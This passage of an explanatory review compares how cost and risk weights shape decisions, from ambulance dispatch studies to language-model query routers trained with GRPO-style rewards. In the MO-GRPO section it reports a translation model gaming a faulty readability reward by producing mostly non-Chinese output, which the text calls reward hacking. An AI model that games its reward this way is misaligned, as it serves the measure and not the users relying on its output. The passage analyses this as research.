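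Hua and Zaman tested the method in an imaginary region with 30 demand points and 5, 10 or 15 ambulances. It cut the average response time by about three seconds compared with always sending the closest free ambulance. They didn't measure survival, but on the Ontario curve, making every response three seconds faster would raise survival by about 0.07 percentage points for patients eight minutes away and 0.2 points for those three minutes away. Some patients could also wait longer even if the average falls, so even these small improvements aren't certain.

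The method is claimed to work for systems of virtually any size, but the tested version stores a separate value for each combination of busy and free ambulances. Fifteen ambulances have 32,768 combinations and 30 have more than a billion, so a large city would need a more compact way to approximate these values.

Guigues and colleagues also start from response time, but weight it by the type of emergency and how well the crew's skills suit that emergency. Their method uses optimisation, not reinforcement learning, to plan ahead. In tests on more than two years of emergency calls from Rio de Janeiro, it achieved shorter response times and better matches between crews and patients than earlier methods. The weights can reflect that a minute matters more in some emergencies than in others, but the tests measure weighted times, not survival.

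### When to send a second ambulance

Lin and colleagues study whether to send a second ambulance in case the first gets stuck in traffic. In one simulated incident in Hong Kong, Google forecast a trip of 712 seconds from one depot and 802 seconds from the other. The simulated trips took 932 and 792 seconds, so sending both ambulances would have saved 140 seconds compared with sending only the one forecast to arrive first.

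Their system, called IDEAL, uses past ambulance trips to predict the travel time on each road and a range of plausible errors. The errors on similar roads move together, since congestion often affects several roads at once. Given the first ambulance's route, the system looks for the plausible traffic conditions under which another route would save the most time. It sends a second ambulance if that saving exceeds a threshold, set by

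(cost of tying up another ambulance) / (added risk to the patient per second of delay)

Suppose tying up an ambulance lowers survival elsewhere by one percentage point. On the Ontario curve, a minute of delay lowers a patient's chance of survival by about 4 points at three minutes and 1.4 points at eight, because delay does more harm early on. The threshold for offsetting the loss elsewhere would then be a time saving of about 15 seconds for a patient at three minutes and 41 seconds for a patient at eight.

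The formula can connect dispatch to survival, but the rule compares the threshold with the largest plausible saving rather than the expected saving. A dispatcher using the 41-second threshold would send a second ambulance even if a saving of that size were very unlikely. A higher threshold could correct for this, but it would no longer have the same clinical meaning.

The researchers tested the system on 1,160 simulated trips to places where cardiac arrests had occurred. The table shows how much later the first ambulance arrived than it would have on the fastest of the three routes simulated for each call.

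| Policy | Extra ambulances | Average delay | Average delay in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed district for each depot | 0% | 59.6 s | 324.1 s |
| Depot with the faster Google forecast | 0% | 5.2 s | 79.8 s |
| Both depots, always | 100% | 3.4 s | 60.9 s |
| IDEAL, second ambulance when useful | 50% | 2.5 s | 43.3 s |
| IDEAL, always two | 100% | 1.0 s | 20.5 s |

Dispatching by Google's forecasts instead of fixed districts saves 54 seconds on average without any extra ambulances. Using IDEAL to send a second ambulance to every call saves only about four more seconds on average. The argument for a second ambulance therefore depends on the rare bad trips, where sending 50% more ambulances nearly halves the delay.

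The study measures time rather than survival, and its simulation treats each call separately. Sending a second ambulance therefore never delays help for another patient in the simulation, although the threshold is supposed to represent that delay. The results show how much time extra ambulances can save for the patients they reach, but not which threshold would save the most lives across a city.

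## Sending questions to language models: weighing accuracy against cost

A company that answers questions with language models must decide when a better chance of a correct answer is worth the price of a more expensive model, much as a dispatcher decides whether to send a second ambulance. *xRouter* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. GPT-5 answered 86% correctly, while the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B answered 48% correctly at less than a hundredth of the cost. Choosing a model for each question is called query routing, and the program that chooses is called a router. The router can itself be a language model, which may also answer the question directly or consult several models in turn.

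### Two ways to charge for cost

A common reward is linear:

success − λ × cost

Success is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the weight on cost. Qian and colleagues' system, xRouter, uses a gated reward instead:

success × (K − λ × cost)

K is a fixed bonus for a correct answer. A wrong answer earns zero, whatever it cost. Qian and colleagues wanted a router that would still try expensive models on hard questions. The linear reward penalises each failed attempt, so it could push the router towards cheap models before the router has learned where the expensive ones help.

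But ignoring the cost of failures can also send the wrong questions to the expensive model. The table illustrates this with arithmetic and does not show results from the paper. K is 1, the expensive model costs 1 per question, and the cheap one costs 0.1. The last two columns give the λ below which the expensive model earns more reward.

| Question | Expensive model succeeds | Cheap model succeeds | Gated reward | Linear reward |
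|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winnable | 90% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Nearly hopeless | 10% | 5% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

With λ at 0.45, the gated reward on the winnable question averages 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 for the expensive model and 0.6 × 0.955 = 0.573 for the cheap one. On the nearly hopeless question, it averages 0.055 for the expensive model and 0.048 for the cheap one. The best router under this reward therefore uses the expensive model only on the nearly hopeless question, where it will probably fail. On 100 such questions, the expensive model adds 5 correct answers at an extra cost of 90, or 18 per added answer. On 100 winnable questions, the same extra cost would have added 30 correct answers, at 3 each.

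This happens because only the ratio between the two success rates matters under the gated reward. Going from 5% to 10% doubles the rate, while going from 60% to 90% raises it by half. The linear reward compares the difference between the rates with λ times the extra cost, so at equal extra cost it never favours the smaller gain.

Under the linear reward, the best rule is to use the expensive model whenever the expected gain in success exceeds a threshold. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) interprets the threshold in a similar router as the result of a multiplier on a quality constraint, like the one on late requests in ride-hailing.

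### A reward that hardly responds to its weight

Pulishetty, Ghantasala and colleagues (2025), in *One Head, Many Models*, compared the linear reward with an exponential one:

success × e^(−cost/λ)

Here λ is the user's willingness to pay, so raising it reduces the weight on cost. They measured how much average performance changed with λ for four pools of models. This sensitivity ranged from 0.0155 to 0.0260 with the linear reward and from 0.0019 to 0.0040 with the exponential one. They suggest that the exponential reward is more stable because it is bounded.

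The test setup may explain more. It used oracle routers, which know in advance how well each model will answer and what it will cost. If answers are either right or wrong, the exponential reward is zero for every wrong answer and positive for every right one, so the oracle picks the cheapest model that answers correctly, whatever λ is. Performance barely changes with λ because λ barely affects the choice, so adjusting it gives an operator little control over spending. With the linear reward, the oracle accepts a cheap wrong answer when willingness to pay is low.

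A real router has to guess which model will succeed, so λ does affect its choices. The exponential reward then favours nearly hopeless questions, as the gated reward does. If λ multiplies cost, the expensive model in the earlier example earns the higher reward for λ up to 0.77 on the nearly hopeless question, but only up to 0.45 on the winnable one.

Tsai and Tran (2026) use an exponential reward of this kind in *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB*. Their router cost about 33% as much as always choosing the highest-quality model, but they report that a noticeable gap in quality remained.

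### What happened when researchers changed the weight

Qian and colleagues trained three routers, with λ at 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the share of correct answers and the average cost per question, multiplied by 1,000.

| Benchmark | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 93%, 3.3 | 94%, 2.2 | 91%, 2.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 77%, 10.5 | 77%, 15.4 | 50%, 8.6 |
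| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71%, 4.9 | 72%, 4.5 | 61%, 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63%, 7.8 | 68%, 7.2 | 42%, 6.4 |

A heavier weight on cost did not reliably reduce spending. In a separate comparison, the router trained with a cost weight of 2 was cheaper and more accurate than the one trained with a weight of 3 on five of eight benchmarks. Qian and colleagues suggest that an extreme penalty hurts accuracy, and that costs then change unpredictably as training adjusts the router to regain it. The published costs also include money spent on wrong answers, which the reward does not count. With only one router for each weight, chance differences in training could explain some of the pattern.

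None of the trained routers came to rely on a single model. On some tasks they called as many as seven models, whereas untrained Qwen models in the same role sent more than 75% of their calls to GPT-5. But the trained routers simply picked a model and formatted its response. They didn't learn to switch models in response to intermediate results, which the researchers had hoped they would.

How much xRouter saves depends on which router it is compared with. On Olympiad Bench, the version trained with a cost-penalty weight of 2 answered 83% of questions correctly. Using GPT-5 as the router got 84% but cost about nine times as much. The small model GPT-5-nano, with no training in routing, got 82% for just over half of xRouter's cost.

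Zhang, Feng and You (2025), in *Router-R1*, use an additive reward:

(1 − α) × success + α × cheapness

Cheapness is a score from 0 to 1. A further penalty for badly formatted output also cancels the other two terms. The table shows results on two sets of factual questions.

| α | Natural Questions: correct | Cost | 2WikiMultiHopQA: correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.8% | 150.6 | 43.4% | 150.8 |
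| 0.6 | 38.8% | 150.0 | 42.2% | 113.8 |
| 0.7 | 31.8% | 32.3 | 23.6% | 31.4 |
| 0.8 | 32.0% | 28.9 | 20.2% | 31.4 |
| 0.9 | 24.4% | 5.5 | 25.2% | 6.5 |

Most of the decline in performance comes between weights of 0.6 and 0.7, although the paper describes it as gradual. An operator who tried only those two weights would see costs on Natural Questions fall by 78% and might never find a setting in between. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the router trained at 0.9 was cheaper and more accurate than those trained at 0.7 and 0.8, so training probably didn't find the best router at those two weights.

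Zhang and colleagues found that the router learned from the cost term to try a small model first and use a larger one only when necessary. With a cost weight of 0.9, the router may have used small models almost exclusively, since the average cost was between 5.3 and 6.5 on all four datasets tested. The paper doesn't give the share of calls to each model at that weight.

The way Router-R1 scores cost may contribute to the jump. It takes the square root of each cost and scores it by where it falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the last 1,000 square roots. If those percentiles are 10 and 14, a cost of 144 scores 0.5. Once the router has moved to cheaper models and the percentiles are 2 and 6, a cost of 16 scores 0.5. The effect of each unit of cost on the reward therefore changes during training, even though α stays fixed.

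Later routers have shown smoother trade-offs. In *RouteWeaver* (2026), raising the cost weight from 0 to 0.1 cut cost by 23% and accuracy by 1.0 percentage point. A weight of 0.3 cut them by 61% and 3.1 points, and a weight of 0.5 by 86% and 11.2 points. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 therefore saved only another 25% of the original cost but lost another 8.1 points of accuracy. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) trained a separate policy at each of 21 weights and matched a strong existing router at 34.0% lower cost at one performance level and 20.8% lower cost at another. Its comparison includes only policies that no other policy beat on both cost and performance, so it leaves out any weights at which training went badly.

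The cost weight also affects which router looks best. *LLMRouter* (2026) reports that one router ranked first on general language tasks when only quality counted, but tenth of eleven at the heaviest cost weight. Such changes in rank can reflect tiny differences in score. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), the order of six routers changed when the cost weight rose from 0 to 0.5, but an operator would hardly notice the difference between them. Their scores ranged from 0.664 to 0.675 at the first weight and from 0.221 to 0.229 at the second.

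Telling a router the cost of each option doesn't necessarily make it use less computation. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026), a language model that hadn't been trained for the task chose how much computation to spend on each problem. It solved 73.8% of the problems, using an average of 71,300 tokens (pieces of text). When the researchers added numerical costs and examples to its instructions, it solved 78.3% but used 88,600 tokens.

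### When the most variable reward dominates

xRouter's training algorithm is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question, GRPO generates a group of attempts, adds up the rewards for each one, and turns the totals into advantages by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

This can cancel the cost weight. Suppose all four attempts at a question are correct, two at a cost of 0.1 and two at 0.2. With K at 1 and λ at 1, the gated rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. With λ at 3, the rewards are 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4, but the advantages are the same. If all four attempts fail, every reward is zero and the router learns nothing from the group. The size of λ matters only when some attempts succeed and others fail, which may be another reason changing it had such irregular effects in xRouter.

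Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that the spread of each reward matters as well as its weight. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

standard deviation of that reward / standard deviation of the total

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The rewards' correlations with the sum are then 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the second reward even though both have equal weight. A weight of 5 on the first reward would balance them, but the standard deviations can differ between questions.

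The researchers tested this on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When they trained a Llama model to translate English into Chinese, 68.7% of its output was not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training. The readability reward favoured non-Chinese output and varied enough to outweigh the accuracy reward. When the researchers omitted the division by the standard deviation, 70.7% of the output was still not in Chinese, because the more variable reward still dominated the sum.

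Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. Two uncorrelated rewards then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. Non-Chinese output fell to 5.6%, and a language model judge preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the original model's 71.7% of the time, compared with 33.2% for GRPO's.

The readability score was a faulty measure, and correcting it also worked. With a large penalty for text in the wrong language, ordinary GRPO produced only 1.2% non-Chinese output and won 71.5% of comparisons. MO-GRPO won 74.0%, so most of its advantage over ordinary GRPO had disappeared.

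Normalising each reward separately also removes any weight the designer has put on it, since multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its standard deviation by ten. Ichihara and colleagues tested only equal weights, but suggest applying unequal ones after normalisation. For a router, such a weight would no longer put a fixed money value on accuracy. If the attempts at one question differ in cost by a tenth of a cent and those at another by five cents, both differences would count equally.

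The researchers also tested fixed scales, which avoid this. They estimated each reward's average and standard deviation once, before training, and used those values throughout. This prevented the reward hacking almost as well, but it requires an extra pass over the data, and the estimates may not suit other kinds of text.

### Adjusting the weights during training

Another approach is to let the weights change as the model learns. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used separate rewards for correct, short and clear answers to train models to solve mathematics problems.

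Their first method keeps the designer's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model increases the hypervolume of the results so far. This should have no effect in standard GRPO, because the factor is the same for every attempt in a group and cancels in the normalisation. So the differences reported for GRPO, such as an average answer of 619 tokens instead of 701, are probably due to chance.

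The second method changes the weights themselves. At each step it computes a gradient for each objective, which is the change to the network that would improve that objective fastest. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in a similar direction to the others. The weights started equal, but the weight on short answers soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Lu and colleagues explain that the model quickly learned to be brief, while accuracy took longer.

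Unlike a multiplier, this method has no stated limit to meet. It moves weight to the objectives on which training can still make progress, which may not be the ones the operator cares about. A router can probably learn to save money quickly by calling cheap models, so the method might reduce the weight on cost even though the models' prices haven't changed.

The evidence that this method of changing the weights beats fixed weights is mixed. With GRPO, it reached 83.6% accuracy with answers averaging 650 tokens, while three sets of fixed weights reached 83.0% to 83.6% with 831 to 861 tokens. But in the experiment on the first method, which used a different learning-rate schedule, fixed weights that favoured short and clear answers reached 83.7% with 650 tokens. So the training settings seem to have mattered at least as much as changing the weights.
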